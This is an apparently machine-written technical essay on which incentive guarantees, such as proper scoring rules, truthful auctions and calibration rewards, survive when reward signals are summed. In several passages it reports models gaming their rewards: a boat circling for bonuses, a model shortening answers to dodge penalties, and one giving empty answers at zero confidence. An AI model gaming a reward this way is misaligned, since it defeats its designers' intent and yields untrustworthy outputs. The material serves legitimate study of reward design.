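# Which incentive guarantees survive when several reward signals are added together

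## Reward signals, sums and incentive guarantees

A *reward signal* is any rule that assigns a number to what an agent does or reports. In reinforcement learning, a training procedure makes behaviour that receives high numbers more frequent. People have long worked under similar rules. Weather services score their forecasters, and auction rules determine who wins and what the winner pays. Some reward signals come with an *incentive guarantee*, a proved statement about which behaviour is best under the reward, or about what cannot happen when the reward increases. These proofs usually cover one reward signal at a time, but designers usually add several together.

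Suppose a developer trains a language model on a weighted sum of three signals. A checker gives 1 point for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise, a length rule gives up to 1 point for brevity, and a second model, acting as judge, gives 1 point if the answer contains nothing harmful. With only the checker, the model maximizes its expected score by giving the answer most likely to be correct. With only the length rule, an empty answer scores highest, and with only the judge, a polite refusal earns the full point. It is not obvious which of these conclusions still hold when the model is trained on the sum.

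Rewards like this are common. *Each Reward to Its Relevant Tokens* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) notes that language models increasingly train against several checkable rewards at once. *Whitened Advantage Summation Policy Optimization* (Olaleye, Moribo and Meribe, 2026) describes a common method, which is to rescale each reward and add them with fixed weights. *Learning When to Act or Refuse* (2026) has a case close to the invented one. For a model that uses software tools, the total is a safety-alignment score from 0 to 3, plus a format score from 0 to 2, minus a penalty on long turns. The penalty for a turn of L tokens (words or pieces of words) is (L − 400)/400 points once L passes 400. A turn of 1,600 tokens therefore loses 3 points, as much as the whole range of the alignment score.

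An added reward term can achieve its own aim while harming something that another part of the reward was there to protect. *Learning to Learn from Context* (2026) describes a model whose reasoning had grown much longer during reinforcement learning. Its developers added a penalty that began at 8,000 tokens and reduced the reward to zero by 16,000. The median length fell to about 4,000 tokens, but accuracy on the test also fell, from 24.6 to 20.91. *When Reasoning Is Not Enough* (2026), which studies the safety of models that handle both images and text, reports that an efficiency term borrowed from earlier systems discouraged the model from asking clarifying questions at the risky points.

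### Policies, returns and weighted sums

A *policy* is an agent's rule for choosing actions, possibly at random. A language model's policy gives the probability of each possible next token, given the text so far. The *return* from one run under a policy π is the sum of the rewards, usually with later rewards reduced by a discount factor. The *expected return*, J(π), is the average return over the randomness in the agent and its environment. When a model writes one answer and gets one score at the end, its expected return is its average score.

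A *weighted sum* of signals R₁, …, Rₙ is the total reward

R = w₁R₁ + w₂R₂ + … + wₙRₙ,

where each weight is a fixed number that is zero or more. A penalty fits this form as a signal with negative values. Since the average of a sum is the sum of the averages, expected returns combine in the same way: J(π) = w₁J₁(π) + … + wₙJₙ(π). Most of the arguments about sums of rewards start from this line.

The brevity weight can determine which of two policies for the three-signal model earns more reward. In a made-up example, a careful policy is right 90% of the time, scores 0.2 for brevity and never writes anything harmful. A terse policy is right 60% of the time, scores 0.9 for brevity and is equally harmless. With weights of 1 for correctness, 0.25 for brevity and 1 for harmlessness, the careful policy earns 0.9 + 0.05 + 1 = 1.95 and the terse one earns 0.6 + 0.225 + 1 = 1.825. With a brevity weight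 of 1, the terse policy earns more, 2.5 against 2.1. The two policies tie at a brevity weight of 3/7, about 0.43. The tie point depends on what the model can do, which the developer generally does not know when setting the weight, so developers usually choose it by trial and error. *GDPO* (2026), a paper on training with several rewards, compares length weights of 1.0, 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25.

The *proxy reward*, the measurable stand-in that an agent trains on, can also differ from the *true reward*, which is what the designer wants. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) opens with a well-known case from a racing game, in which a boat spins in circles collecting bonus items instead of following the track. *From Refuse to Richness* (2026) describes a newer case with language models, in which early training runs rewarded only factual support. Responses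 became much shorter within a few steps, because writing fewer sentences is the safest way to avoid unsupported ones.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback uses a proxy that is itself learned. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) sets out the usual three steps. Developers first train a model to imitate answers that people wrote. They then show people pairs of answers, record which one each person prefers, and fit a reward model that predicts those preferences. Finally, they use reinforcement learning to raise the scores that the reward model gives the first model's answers. Developers can also fit more than one reward model, such as one for helpfulness and another for harmlessness, and add their scores.

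### A score that makes honest forecasts pay

The oldest relevant guarantee comes from weather forecasting. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, complained that scoring systems tempted forecasters into "hedging" or "playing the system" by forecasting something other than what they thought would happen. Brier proposed asking forecasters for a probability and penalizing the squared error.

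A *scoring rule* assigns a number to a probability forecast once the outcome is known. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) gives the standard definitions. A rule is *proper* if forecasters can never expect to score higher by reporting anything other than their actual belief. It is *strictly proper* if they expect any other report to score lower.

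Take an event that either happens (x = 1) or does not (x = 0). The forecaster believes it has probability p and reports q. The Brier score, written so that higher is better, is −(q − x)². Its expected value, by the forecaster's own lights, is

−p(1 − q)² − (1 − p)q²  
= −(q² − 2pq + p)  
= −(q − p)² − p(1 − p).

The last term does not contain q, so the report cannot affect it. The first term is zero when q = p and negative otherwise. The honest report is therefore the unique best one, which makes the Brier score strictly proper.

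With p = 0.7, the expected score is −0.21 for an honest report, −0.25 for a report of 0.9, and −0.30 for a report of 1. The honest report does best because the penalty is the square of the distance between q and x. If the penalty were the distance itself, it would average 0.42 for the honest report and only 0.30 for a report of 1, so a forecaster who thought rain 70% likely would do best to report it as certain.

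In Brier's own example, which fits the formula, it rained on three of ten occasions. His original scale counts rain and no rain separately, which doubles the figures, and lower scores are better. A forecaster who said 30% every time would have scored 0.42, which is twice 0.3 × 0.7. One who said 20% every time would have scored 0.44; the extra 0.02 is twice the square of the 0.1 error. The actual forecasts varied with the weather and scored 0.19, so the score rewards knowledge as well as honesty.

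Honesty in this sense differs from *calibration*, which is how closely a forecaster's stated confidence matches how often the forecaster is right. A forecaster can sincerely report a belief that is wrong. Brier also tabulated a longer series of 85 forecasts, in which it rained only about half the time when the stated chance was 80% or more.

### An auction that makes honest bids pay

A *truthful mechanism* is a rule for decisions and payments under which no participant gains by misreporting. Economists also call such a rule strategyproof or incentive-compatible. The standard example is the second-price auction, which William Vickrey analysed in 1961 in *Counterspeculation, Auctions, and Competitive Sealed Tenders*. Everyone submits a sealed bid, and the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid.

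Suppose an object is worth 10 to one bidder. If the highest rival bid is 7, a bid of 10 wins at a price of 7, for a gain of 3. Bidding 8 would bring the same gain, since the bidder's own bid does not set the price, but bidding 6 would lose the object. If the highest rival bid is 12, a bid of 10 loses and costs nothing, while a bid of 13 wins at a price of 12, for a loss of 2. Whatever the rivals bid, bidding below the true value can only forfeit a profitable purchase, and bidding above it can only add an unprofitable one. Vickrey's argument assumes that the bidders are not colluding.

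The more familiar auction rule, under which winners pay what they bid, does not make truthful bidding optimal. Vickrey analyzed the case of N similar bidders whose values are spread evenly between 0 and 1. In equilibrium, each bids (N − 1)/N of their true value, so with two bidders, each bids half their value.

Forecasts and bids look like different subjects, and their literatures grew up largely apart. Frongillo and Kash (2012), in *General Truthfulness Characterizations Via Convex Analysis*, put them under one definition. An agent has private information t and reports t′. Write A(t′, t) for what the agent then expects to receive. The rule is truthful if

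A(t′, t) ≤ A(t, t) for every t and t′.

For the forecaster, t is a belief and A is an expected score. For the bidder, t is the value of the object and A is that value, if the bidder wins, minus the price. The forecaster's inequality holds on average over outcomes, but the second-price bidder's holds for each set of rival bids.

### Three kinds of guarantee

The inequality above guarantees that no misreport beats an honest report, but it doesn't cover anything the agent does besides reporting. For example, a forecaster under the Brier score has no reason to lie about the chance of rain, but might still have a reason to seed the clouds.

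A guarantee about the *best behaviour* states which policies have the highest expected return, or that a change to the reward does not change which policies are best. The checker in the three-signal example has a simple guarantee of this kind, since a policy maximises the checker's average score exactly when it always gives an answer most likely to be right. The checker has no guarantee about reports of confidence. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) note in *Beyond Binary Rewards* that such a reward gives the same score to a lucky guess as to a well-founded answer.

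The most demanding kind of guarantee covers every change that raises the reward, including changes far from the optimum. Skalse and colleagues call two rewards *hackable* if some change of policy raises one and lowers the other. If a proxy is unhackable, raising it never lowers the true reward. In their example, a robot chooses which rooms to clean out of an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and the true reward is 1 for each clean room. A proxy that gives 1 each for the attic and bedroom and ignores the kitchen is unhackable among these choices. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because switching from cleaning the bedroom and kitchen to cleaning only the attic raises the proxy from 0 to 1 and lowers the true reward from 2 to 1.

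The attic-only proxy also shows how much the last two kinds can differ. Cleaning all three rooms still earns the maximum under this proxy, so the behaviour the owner wants remains among the best. But a robot that improves step by step under the proxy can get worse at what the owner wants, and it can stop there, because cleaning only the attic earns the same maximum.

### What a reward makes best and what training reaches

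Guarantees about the best report or the best behaviour describe the optimum, which training may not reach because it takes a limited number of steps from a particular starting point, using noisy gradient estimates. Skalse and colleagues give this as a reason for their strict definition, noting that reinforcement learning with large neural networks often settles on policies that are not optimal and can later jump to quite different ones.

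Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026), in *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, measured the gap in a case where the theory is clear. They trained one language model, GPT-OSS-120B, to forecast news events, using 7,076 questions whose answers had since become known. They ran the training five times, each with a different strictly proper score as the only reward, and kept the data, number of steps and other settings the same. Under all five rewards, the model's best report is its true belief. On 965 new questions, the five trained models still differed in *expected calibration error*, the average difference between stated probability and observed frequency after sorting the forecasts into ten bins.

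| Reward in training | Expected calibration error |
|---|---|
| Logarithmic score | 0.043 |
| Beta(2,8) score | 0.045 |
| Spherical score | 0.054 |
| Brier score | 0.057 |
| Beta(8,8) score | 0.095 |
| No forecasting training | 0.110 |

The Beta(8,8) score may have done poorly because of its shape. It varies mostly near a forecast of 0.5 and is almost flat near 0 and 1, so a good and a poor forecast of an unlikely event receive nearly the same score. The five-way comparison used only one training run per reward, so some of the spread may also be luck. Either way, the result doesn't contradict any theorem, because propriety does not guarantee that training will reach the optimum in 200 steps.

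Even a model that is close to the optimum on its training questions may not be close on other questions. Damani and colleagues trained a model on the sum of two signals, correctness and a Brier score for stated confidence, and proved that the best policy under that sum is calibrated. The model's calibration error was 0.03 on the kind of question used in training and 0.21 on average across other question sets.

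### The question, stated exactly

Suppose an agent has a fixed set of things it can do or report, and the reward signals R₁, …, Rₙ all have some property P, such as "strictly proper", "truthful for every bidder", or "unhackable with respect to this true reward". Does w₁R₁ + … + wₙRₙ also have P for every choice of non-negative weights?

At least one weight must be above zero, since a reward that is always zero makes every behaviour equally good and no strict guarantee could hold. The designer must also fix the weights in advance. If a weight can depend on the agent's report, the total is no longer a weighted sum in the sense defined above, and the agent has another way to influence its reward.

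A proof that a property survives when signals are added must cover all weights, but one pair of signals with one pair of weights is enough to show that it doesn't. Some properties survive only under a further condition, which then has to be identified.

The three-signal model is a harder case because its signals do not share a property. The checker rewards right answers, while the length rule does not depend on correctness. For such mixtures, it is useful to ask what properties the other signals must have, or how small their weights must be, for one signal's guarantee to hold for the total.

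## Why truthfulness survives addition, and the conditions it needs

Truthfulness survives addition for every choice of non-negative weights, and the proof takes only a few lines. Suppose that n rewards all satisfy the inequality that defines truthfulness, so that for every true type t and every report t′

Aᵢ(t′, t) ≤ Aᵢ(t, t).

Multiplying both sides by a weight of zero or more preserves the inequality. Adding up the n results gives

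w₁A₁(t′, t) + … + wₙAₙ(t′, t) ≤ w₁A₁(t, t) + … + wₙAₙ(t, t).

No misreport has a higher expected total than an honest report, so the sum is truthful. If one term with a positive weight is strictly truthful, every misreport has a lower expected value on that term than an honest report, so the sum is strictly truthful too. The other terms may give a misreport the same expected value as an honest report, but not a higher one.

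Meteorologists use this rule to construct scores. *Proper Scoring Rules for Multivariate Probabilistic Forecasts based on Aggregation and Transformation* (Pic, Dombry and colleagues, 2024) builds scores for complicated forecasts, such as the weather over a whole map, by adding simpler proper scores that each evaluate one feature.

A sum can even be strictly proper when none of its terms is. Suppose a forecaster gives probabilities for sun, cloud and rain. A Brier score for "rain or no rain" doesn't depend on how the forecaster divides the remaining probability between sun and cloud, so many reports tie for the best expected score. The same is true of a Brier score for "sun or no sun". But only the forecaster's true belief gets the best expected score under the sum, because the probabilities of rain and sun determine the probability of cloud. The continuous ranked probability score, which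 Pic and colleagues describe as the most popular score for single-quantity weather forecasts, extends this idea to amounts such as millimetres of rain. It integrates the Brier score for "at most z millimetres" over every threshold z.

The weights do not affect which report is best, but they can change the order of the others. *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which the true probability is 0.7 and two forecasters report 0.9 and 0.51. The Brier score is higher on average for 0.51. The spherical score, which divides the probability given to the actual outcome by the length of the vector of probabilities, is higher on average for 0.9. With equal weights, 0.9 has the higher average total, but 0.51 overtakes it once the Brier score has a little more than four times the weight of the spherical score. This may matter in training,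 where a model is usually choosing among imperfect forecasts.

### How small violations add up

The same steps work for rewards that are only nearly truthful. If a misreport can raise the i-th reward by at most εᵢ, then it can raise the weighted sum by at most w₁ε₁ + … + wₙεₙ.

One penalty from the previous section equals the absolute difference between forecast and outcome. Under it, a forecaster who believes the event has probability p, with p below one half, expects to lose 2p(1 − p) by reporting p but only p by reporting 0. The gain from misreporting is p(1 − 2p), which is largest at p = 0.25, where it equals 0.125. If a designer adds this penalty, with a weight of 0.2, to a Brier score with a weight of 1, a forecaster can gain no more than 0.2 × 0.125 = 0.025 by misreporting.

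The actual gain is usually smaller than the bound, because the misreport that gains most under one term loses reward under another. At p = 0.25, the best report under this sum is 0.20, and it gains only 0.0025. Reporting 0 would lose 0.0625 under the Brier score.

The Brier term also limits how far a misreport can be from the truth and still beat honesty. A report off by d lowers the expected Brier reward by d², so a report that beats honesty can be off by at most the square root of 0.025, or about 0.16. Two rewards that are not truthful can also have a truthful sum, if one favors high forecasts and the other favors low forecasts by the same amount.

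### The convex function behind every truthful reward

The rule also has a geometric explanation. For a fixed report t′, the agent's expected reward can be graphed against its true type t. For a forecaster, the graph is a straight line, since the expected score is p times the score if it rains plus (1 − p) times the score if it doesn't. A bidder's expected gain from a given bid is also a straight line when graphed against the value of the object. Each possible report gives one such line, and an agent of type t does best by choosing the report whose line is highest at t.

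Let G(t) be the height of the highest line at t. The upper edge of a set of straight lines is always convex, meaning that it never bends downwards. A reward is truthful exactly when the line for each report t′ touches this edge at t′, which gives

A(t′, t) = G(t′) + d(t′)(t − t′),

where d(t′) is the slope of the line. A line that touches a convex curve never rises above it, so an agent of type t cannot do better than G(t), which it gets by reporting t. In the other direction, if a reward is truthful, the line for report t is the highest one at t, so it must touch the edge there.

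Leonard Savage proved a version of this for scoring rules in 1971, and Gneiting and Raftery generalized it. Frongillo and Kash extended it to cover scoring rules and single-agent mechanisms together. With several agents, it applies to each one if the others' reports are held fixed.

For the Brier score, the expected score from honestly reporting a belief p is G(p) = p² − p, which has slope 2p − 1. A forecaster who believes 0.4 therefore expects −0.24 from an honest report. If the forecaster reports 0.6 instead, the expected score is the height at 0.4 of the line tangent to G at 0.6. That line has a height of −0.24 at 0.6 and a slope of 0.2, so its height at 0.4 is −0.28. The misreport lowers the expected score by 0.04, which is the square of the difference between the report and the belief.

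For a second-price auction in which the highest rival bid is 7, G(t) is zero up to t = 7 and t − 7 after that. Its slope is 0 when the bidder loses and 1 when the bidder wins. Bids of 8 and 10 correspond to the same line, so the auction is truthful but not strictly truthful. Frongillo and Kash use the same picture to recover economist Roger Myerson's 1981 result that, in the simplest setting, payments that make a sale rule truthful exist exactly when a higher reported value never reduces what the agent gets.

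When rewards are added, their convex functions and the slopes of those functions add in the same proportions. A sum of convex functions with positive weights is convex, so the total is truthful. The convex functions also help with negative weights, which the proof excludes. With a weight of −1 on the Brier score alone, a forecaster who believes 0.7 does best to report 0. But subtracting up to twice the Brier score from a logarithmic score keeps the total truthful, because the logarithmic score's function curves upwards at least twice as strongly as the Brier score's everywhere.

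### What the proof assumes

The inequality proof relies on four assumptions:

- Every term scores the same report and concerns the same type.
- The weights are non-negative numbers fixed in advance.
- The agent is risk-neutral, so it cares only about the expected total.
- The report does not affect the agent's pay in any other way, such as through what other people do later.

The first assumption fails when two scores have different honest answers. As Witkowski and colleagues note, a forecaster who must give a single number does best to report the mean under squared error and the median under absolute error. Suppose a farmer thinks a crop will yield 0 with probability 0.6 and 1 otherwise. The mean is 0.4 and the median is 0. If the farmer's penalty is the squared error plus the absolute error, the best report is 0.3, which is neither. The conflict disappears if the farmer reports the whole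 distribution and the scorer works out its mean and median, since both terms then score the same report. A correctness reward plus a Brier score for confidence needs a separate argument, because the agent chooses an answer as well as a confidence level. Auctions run together also need a separate argument when the value of one object depends on winning another.

The weights must not depend on the outcome either. If a forecaster's Brier score counts double when it rains, a forecaster who thinks rain is 50% likely does best to report 67%. Witkowski and colleagues describe a less obvious case, in which an organizer divides each forecaster's score by the sum of everyone's scores so that the shares add up to 1. The divisor can differ between outcomes, which gives forecasters an incentive to shift their reports towards the less likely one. Suppose the score is 1 minus the squared error and a single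 rival reports 0.5. A forecaster who believes the probability is 0.9 expects a share of 0.532 from reporting honestly and 0.536 from reporting 0.85.

Risk aversion has a similar effect. Suppose a forecaster is paid 1 minus the squared error in dollars, and their utility is the square root of their payment. If they believe an event has a probability of 0.9, their best report is about 0.83, which pays slightly less if the event happens but more if it doesn't. Risk aversion also makes unrelated payments matter. A risk-neutral forecaster can ignore any income that the report doesn't affect, but a risk-averse one who will lose money if it rains can insure against that loss by overstating the chance of rain. Ban (2018), in *Strategy-Proof Incentives for Predictions*, notes that designers can correct proper scores for known attitudes to risk.

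### Several rounds of forecasting

The fourth assumption often fails when an agent reports more than once. In a common prediction market design introduced by the economist Robin Hanson, anyone can replace the market's current forecast with a new one and receive the new forecast's score minus the score of the one it replaced. Someone who trades once has an incentive to report truthfully, because the subtracted score doesn't depend on their report.

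Now suppose that Alice trades, then Bob, then Alice again. If S(r) is the score of forecast r, Alice's total is

S(r₁) − S(r₀) + S(r₃) − S(r₂),

where r₀ is the starting forecast, r₁ and r₃ are Alice's forecasts and r₂ is Bob's. Each of Alice's two payments is truthful alone. But Bob learns from r₁ before choosing r₂, and the better r₂ is, the less Alice can earn by improving on it.

Ban gives an example in which an expert should stay silent. The public wants to know a number x. Every clue is either x + ε or x − ε, with equal probability, so finding x requires two different clues, whose average is x. The expert gets a clue on Sunday, the public gets one on Monday, and the expert gets another on Tuesday. If the expert publishes the first clue, the public has a 50% chance of learning x on Monday, and the expert has only a 25% chance of being the one to reveal it on Tuesday. If the expert says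 nothing on Sunday, that chance is 75%. Under the logarithmic score, the reward for revealing x exactly is so large that the expert does better by staying silent on Sunday.

Alice can also lie. *Computing Equilibria of Prediction Markets via Persuasion* (2020) considers three options for her first move, which are telling the truth, withholding information and bluffing. Which one earns her the most depends on how her information is related to Bob's. *False Consensus, Information Theory, and Prediction Markets* (2022) analyses the case where traders earn the amount of information they add. Alice then earns I(A; W) if she reveals her information before Bob reveals his, and I(A; W | B) if she reveals it after, where A and B are Alice's and Bob's information, W is the event, and I measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another.

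If Alice and Bob have the same clue, it is worthless after Bob has used it, so Alice should reveal it at once. If each has a random bit and the event happens when the bits differ, Alice's bit alone doesn't help predict the event, but it determines the outcome once Bob's is known, so Alice should wait. These are extreme cases of what economists call substitutes and complements, respectively.

Part of the guarantee survives. *Informational Substitutes* (2017) proves that in every equilibrium, each trader reports truthfully at their last opportunity. If the traders' signals are substitutes in a sufficiently strong sense, each trader also reports truthfully before the next new trader gets a turn.

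Few realistic cases meet that condition. Ban analyzed normally distributed signals. Under the logarithmic score, early honesty is best if the traders' signals are only weakly correlated, but under the Brier score it is never best for repeated predictions. Ban's remedy is to multiply each forecast's score by a factor that depends on when the trader made it, so that waiting costs money. With a steep enough discount, this restores prompt honesty for normal signals unless they are perfectly correlated. A simpler remedy is to pay everyone the score of the final forecast, but then nobody has a reason to hurry, and people who contribute nothing still get paid.

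### Forecasters who cooperate

A reward can also depend on someone else's report when forecasters share their money. Suppose one forecaster believes the chance of rain is 0.4, another believes it is 0.8, and each pays a penalty equal to their squared error. If both report honestly, their joint penalty is 0.36 + 0.04 = 0.40 if it rains and 0.16 + 0.64 = 0.80 if it doesn't. If both report 0.6, their joint penalty is 0.32 if it rains and 0.72 if it doesn't. Either way, they save 0.08, which they can split.

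Each score is still strictly proper. The forecaster who believes the probability is 0.4 expects to lose 0.04 by reporting 0.6. But this forecaster also expects the partner to gain 0.12 by moving from an honest report of 0.8 to 0.6. The partner reasons the same way. Once they agree to share, each forecaster's income depends on both reports, and the proof of truthfulness no longer applies.

The saving comes from a simple identity. If n forecasters have beliefs pᵢ with mean m, then for either outcome x

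Σ(pᵢ − x)² = Σ(pᵢ − m)² + n(m − x)².

The left side is the joint penalty for honest reports, and the last term is the joint penalty if everyone reports m. The difference, Σ(pᵢ − m)², doesn't depend on the weather and is positive unless everyone agrees. It grows with the square of the disagreement, so reporting m reduces the joint penalty nine times as much when beliefs are 0.2 and 0.8 as when they are 0.4 and 0.6.

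According to Freeman, Pennock and colleagues (2020), in *Preventing Arbitrage from Collusion When Eliciting Probabilities*, Simon French had found this problem by 1985 for the Brier score and other concave scores. Chun and Shachter (2012), in *Strictly Proper Mechanisms with Cooperating Players*, proved that it affects every strictly proper score for a yes-or-no event. The gap between a report's scores in rain and in dry weather is the slope of G at that report. The colluders all report the same q, chosen so that the slope at q is the average of the slopes at their true beliefs. This keeps the group's total gap the same, so the group gains the same amount whether or not it rains. Because the score is strictly proper, someone who believed q would expect a higher score from reporting q than from reporting anything else. The group's expected gain under belief q is therefore positive, and because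 the gain is the same in both outcomes, it is certain.

Chun and Shachter point out that the forecasters don't need to know about the collusion. A website could collect their forecasts, submit the average for each of them, pay them what their own forecasts would have earned and keep the difference. Organizers would see a consensus that doesn't exist. But if they only want the average forecast and use the Brier score, their only loss is the extra money they pay.

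Changing the payments can prevent this kind of collusion. For two forecasters, paying each one their own score minus the other's is enough. The subtracted score doesn't depend on the forecaster's own report, so honesty remains the unique best choice, and the joint payment is always zero. Larger groups are harder because no coalition can be allowed to gain. Chun and Shachter thought a complete solution was unlikely. Freeman and colleagues found one for forecasts that stay away from 0 and 1. However, with five forecasters limited to the range from 0.1 to 0.9, it could require payments of about 10¹³.

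Neyman and Roughgarden (2021), in *Strictly Proper Contract Functions Can Be Arbitrage-Free*, then solved the problem without that restriction. Each of the m forecasters receives their own quadratic score, minus (m − 1)² times the score of the others' average forecast, plus a multiple of the average probability the others gave to the actual outcome. Only the first term depends on the forecaster's own report, so the rule is strictly proper. The other terms make a coalition's total depend only on the average of its reports. For suitable multiples, changing that average lowers the total in at least one outcome.

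This rules out a guaranteed profit but not an expected one. *Strictly Proper Scoring Mechanisms Without Expected Arbitrage* (2024) notes that under Neyman and Roughgarden's rule, forecasters can still collude in ways they all expect to profit from.

Some collusion doesn't require side payments. When there is no outcome to check, as with customer reviews, a website can score reports against one another. *Mechanisms for Making Crowds Truthful* (Jurca and Faltings, 2014) describes customers of a plumber who get $1.54 if they and another customer both report good work, $2.62 if both report bad work, and nothing if they disagree. If the others are honest, a customer earns the most by being honest too, about $1.40 on average. But if everyone always reports bad work, everyone gets $2.62. When several such rewards are added together, honesty is still an equilibrium, by the same proof as before, but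 so is any pattern of false reporting that is an equilibrium under each reward.

### Prizes for the highest total

Forecasting tournaments usually add up each entrant's proper scores over many events and give a prize to whoever has the highest total. The total is proper, but the prize isn't a weighted sum of scores. An entrant who only wants to win cares about the probability of finishing first.

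Witkowski and colleagues show what can go wrong when one forecaster believes an event has a probability of 0.8 and another believes it is 0.9. If both report honestly, the first forecaster wins only if the event doesn't happen, which they think has a 20% chance. If they instead report slightly more than 0.9, they win whenever the event happens, which they think has an 80% chance.

The winner of a 2017 competition on the data-science site Kaggle to predict college basketball results described modelling the other entrants' likely submissions as well as the games, then searching for the entry with the best chance of winning a prize.

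Rewarding everyone with their score and adding a bonus for the winner reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. In the same example, moving from 0.8 to just above 0.9 lowers the expected reward from the Brier score by 0.01 and raises the chance of the bonus by 60 percentage points. The misreport is therefore worthwhile if the bonus is worth more than about 0.017. The bound on small violations applies here too, so a bonus of b can't justify a misreport that is off by more than the square root of b.

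Witkowski and colleagues prove that no contest can make honesty strictly best if the reports and outcomes fully determine the winner. There are only finitely many possible winners but infinitely many possible reports, so some misreports must do as well as the truth. Their solution is a lottery. With n forecasters, each one's chance of winning is

1/n + (1/n)(own score − average score of the others),

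using a score between 0 and 1. The chance of winning is now itself a strictly proper score. If the scores are 1 minus the squared error, the forecaster who believes 0.8 expects a 50.5% chance of winning with an honest report and 49.4% with a report of 0.95. For several events, the organizer can average the chances, and the addition rule keeps the lottery truthful.

The drawback is that luck largely decides the prize, since no forecaster's chance of winning can exceed 2/n. A second version holds a separate lottery for each event and gives the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. With enough independent events, the most accurate forecaster almost always wins. Honesty is still strictly best, as long as forecasters also treat the events as independent.

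### Rewards with different best actions

A sum of truthful rewards is still truthful because reporting t is the best action under each of them. The same argument works for any behaviour that is best under every term. Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof (2021), in *Combining reward information from multiple sources*, prove a version of this for two rewards. If one behaviour is best under both, any behaviour that earned more under a mixture would have to earn more under at least one of the two, which is impossible.

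When the best actions differ, the sum can favour something that neither reward favours alone. In one of their examples, an assistant is booking a flight and can choose among four:

| Flight | Penalty if time matters most (cost + 9 × hours) | Penalty if cost matters most (9 × cost + hours) | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1, 9 hours | 82 | 18 | 100 |
| $2, 5 hours | 47 | 23 | 70 |
| $6, 2 hours | 24 | 56 | 80 |
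| $9, 1 hour | 18 | 82 | 100 |

One penalty favours the fastest flight and the other favours the cheapest, but their sum favours the $2 flight. This is a reasonable compromise, and such compromises are often the reason for adding rewards.

The compromise may lack something that both original choices had. Krasheninnikov and colleagues construct a small problem in which an agent must choose one of three states and stay there. Each state has three features. One reward counts only the first feature, and the other counts only the second. Each reward alone leads the agent to a different state, but the third feature is 1 in both. The sum of the rewards leads it to the remaining state, where the third feature is 0.

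Feature values of (1, 0, 1), (0, 1, 1) and (0.8, 0.8, 0), for example, produce this result. The first reward is highest in the first state, at 1 against 0 and 0.8, and the second reward is highest in the second state. Their sum is highest in the third state, at 1.6 against 1 in each of the others. If the third feature were a household robot's use of soap when washing dishes, neither reward would depend on soap, and so neither would their sum. A designer who tested each reward separately would still see the robot use soap both times, but the robot trained on the sum would not use it.

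Krasheninnikov and colleagues propose combining the behaviours instead of the rewards. Their method simulates agents that follow one reward or the other and infers rewards that would explain the mixture of their behaviours. Any feature that has the same average value under both original behaviours keeps that value. In the small problem, the agent would go to one of the first two states and keep the third feature, but its total would be 1 instead of 1.6.

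## Adding a confidence score to a correctness reward

Damani and colleagues call their method of training on correctness plus a Brier score Reinforcement Learning with Calibration Rewards (RLCR). The model gives an answer and a confidence q between 0 and 1. With c = 1 for a correct answer and c = 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

c − (q − c)².

At a confidence of 0.8, a correct answer earns 1 − 0.04 = 0.96 and a wrong one earns −0.64.

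The addition rule does not cover this sum, because the model chooses the answer whose correctness it predicts, whereas a weather forecaster cannot choose the weather. The model can get a perfect Brier score by giving an answer that is sure to be wrong and reporting a confidence of 0. Damani and colleagues took a model already trained for correctness and continued its training on the Brier score alone. It began to give empty or trivial answers with confidence 0, and its calibration error and accuracy both fell to zero.

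### Why the sum keeps both incentives

Suppose an answer has probability p of being correct. The expected Brier score is −(q − p)² − p(1 − p), as before, so the expected reward at confidence q is

p − p(1 − p) − (q − p)²  
= p² − (q − p)².

Only the last term contains q, and it is zero when q = p, so the best confidence for any answer is its actual chance of being right. The correctness reward doesn't change this, because it doesn't depend on q. The same argument works for any strictly proper score with any positive weight.

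An answer given with honest confidence therefore has an expected reward of p², which is higher for answers that are more likely to be right. For answers with a 60%, 30% and 0% chance of being right, the expected rewards are 0.36, 0.09 and 0. Misreporting confidence can't make a less likely answer the better choice, because no answer's expected reward can exceed its own p². The best policy is to give the answer most likely to be right and report its true probability.

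### How much weight the confidence score can have

The second half of the proof depends on the weights. If the Brier score has weight β, an answer with honest confidence is worth

p − βp(1 − p).

The slope of this expression is 1 − β(1 − 2p), which has its minimum of 1 − β at p = 0. The value therefore rises with p over the whole range only if β is at most 1. At β = 2, an answer with a 30% chance of being right is worth 0.3 − 0.42 = −0.12, while a deliberately wrong answer with confidence 0 is worth 0. The wrong answer earns a higher reward whenever p is below 1 − 1/β, which is one half at β = 2. RLCR uses β = 1, the largest weight that avoids this problem.

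For any other score, let f(q) be the total reward for a correct answer at confidence q, and g(q) the total for a wrong one. With honest confidence, the value of an answer that has probability p of being correct is the convex function from the previous section, and its slope at p is f(p) − g(p). The slope of a convex function never falls, so if it is nonnegative at zero, it is nonnegative everywhere. The test is therefore whether, at zero confidence, a correct answer earns at least as much as a wrong one. RLCR passes because both earn 0. With β = 2, the test fails because the correct answer earns −1 and the wrong one earns 0.

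*On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) proves a general version of this result that also covers cases where the reward for correctness depends on the stated confidence.

The logarithmic score fails the test at every weight, because the penalty for a correct answer grows without limit as its confidence approaches zero. With a correctness reward of 1 and the natural-log score, an honest answer is worth

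p + p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p).

If a logarithmic confidence score is added to a reward of 1 for correctness, an answer with a 50% chance of being correct, reported with honest confidence, earns 0.5 − 0.693 = −0.193 on average. A deliberately wrong answer with confidence 0 earns 0, so it is better until the chance of being correct reaches about 65%. The combined reward can also favor the less likely of two honest guesses, since an answer with a 10% chance of being correct earns −0.225 on average and one with a 25% chance earns −0.312.

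A larger correctness reward reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. If a correct answer earns 10, a deliberately wrong answer has a higher expected reward than the best guess only when that guess has less than about a 1 in 8,000 chance of being right. Limiting the confidence to a range such as 0.01 to 0.99 removes the problem, provided that a correct answer earns at least ln 99, about 4.6. Tan and colleagues also propose a score that gives q for a correct answer and q + ln(1 − q) for a wrong one. This score keeps the logarithmic score's harsh penalty for confident errors and passes the test at zero.

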